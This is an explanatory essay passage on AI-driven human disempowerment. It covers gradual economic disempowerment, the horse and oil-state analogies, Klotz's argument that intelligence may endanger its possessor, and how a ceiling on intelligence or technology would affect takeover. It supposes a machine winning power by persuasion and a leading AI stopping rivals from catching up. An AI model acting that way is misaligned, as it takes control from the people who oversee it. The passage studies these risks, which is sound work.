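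One argument is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 percent of its income for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying coffee, and the customer can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work too. If machines did nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. They could no longer strike effectively. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

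Several pressures would push in this direction. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower than their rivals. Employers would pay no minimum wage or social contributions for AI. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without. Companies that profited from the change could spend some of the profit persuading voters and politicians not to stop it. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, because every owner could be following the same incentives. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete plan for solving it.

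They distinguish two outcomes. In one, *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose machines control 1 percent of the economy and their part grows by 20 percent a year, while the part people control grows by 3 percent. After 30 years the two parts are about equal, and people control 2.4 times as much wealth as at the start. After 60 years they control almost six times as much, but this is only about 1 percent of the total. Their total wealth never falls, which is one reason people might not resist.

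In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford what they need. This could happen if machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and it is the outcome closest to what happened to gorillas.

Horses may be a better comparison than gorillas, because they did work that machines later took over. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers switched to tractors because they were cheaper, not because they disliked horses. Unlike horses, people can vote, and they can gain from the machines that replace them by owning shares in the companies that make them. How people fare therefore depends largely on how widely they own AI companies, or on whether governments tax those companies and share out the money.

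Oil-rich countries give some idea of what governments do when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Norway has spent its oil money largely for the benefit of its people, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. In several other countries, rulers have used oil money to avoid giving citizens a say. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs soldiers, teachers and clerks.

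The economic part of the argument depends on AI being different from earlier machines, which also replaced workers but hardly changed the share of income paid as wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect this difference because AI could compete with people at almost every mental task, including those in the new jobs that automation creates. Heylighen notes that AI has so far affected employment less than many people predicted. This is consistent with the argument, since the effect should be small while companies still need people for part of the work.

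### Could intelligence endanger its possessor?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence is much of an advantage. Horseshoe crabs have nothing like it, yet they have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as modern humans. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, flexible in diet, and able to shelter underground or in water. Mammals developed larger brains afterwards. Today, mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

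Klotz adds that humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years. He thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the whole species that uses it. The danger would come from being able to change the world faster than one can predict the results, so an AI with good aims would face it too.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it compares one species with a whole lineage. No species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. Intelligence may not be the only trait that creates such dangers. Cyanobacteria, another of Klotz's examples of durability, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth and may have set off a severe ice age. Klotz accepts that the human record is too short to settle the matter, and that an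 intelligent species, unlike horseshoe crabs, might deflect an asteroid.

Even if he is right, the comparison with gorillas is no more comforting. A species can dominate others for a few centuries and then destroy itself, and gorillas would gain nothing from a nuclear war between humans. People who depended on a more capable system would suffer from its mistakes even if it meant well. His argument does weaken the idea that such a system would necessarily stay in power for long.

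### What a ceiling would change

If intelligence has a low ceiling, not far above the best human minds, no machine could be as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a gorilla. Machines could still be faster, cheaper and far more numerous. Genewein and colleagues describe a future they call *cognitive industrialization*, in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity, as cloth did after the invention of power looms. Falling costs would be enough to bring this about, without further breakthroughs in ability. A low ceiling would therefore make sudden defeat by an incomprehensible mind much less likely, but it would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

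A low ceiling on technology would also help people. If few important inventions remained, a highly intelligent machine could not build weapons that people were unable to counter, and a conflict would depend more on numbers and resources, nearly all of which people have at the start. But the machine could still win by persuasion, or by using existing tools to run companies and armies better than people do.

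A practical plateau in technology would be less reassuring than a hard limit at the same level, because it might hold back human researchers but not cheaper machine ones.

If the ceiling on technology is distant, it offers no protection in any period that matters to people now alive. The gap between machines and humans could then become as large as the one between humans and gorillas. Whether it did would depend on how quickly machines could turn ideas into working technology. Any harm to people would depend on the machines' aims and on who controlled them.

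Whether technology has a ceiling would make little difference at first, but it would later affect whether others could catch up with the leader. With no ceiling, if two rivals grow at the same exponential rate and one starts 100 times ahead, it stays 100 times ahead. If both face the same ceiling, the leader slows down as it gets close and the follower catches up. A ceiling could therefore let people, or other AI systems, eventually match the first system to reach it, provided they kept enough resources and freedom to continue their own research. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have a strong reason to stop them.
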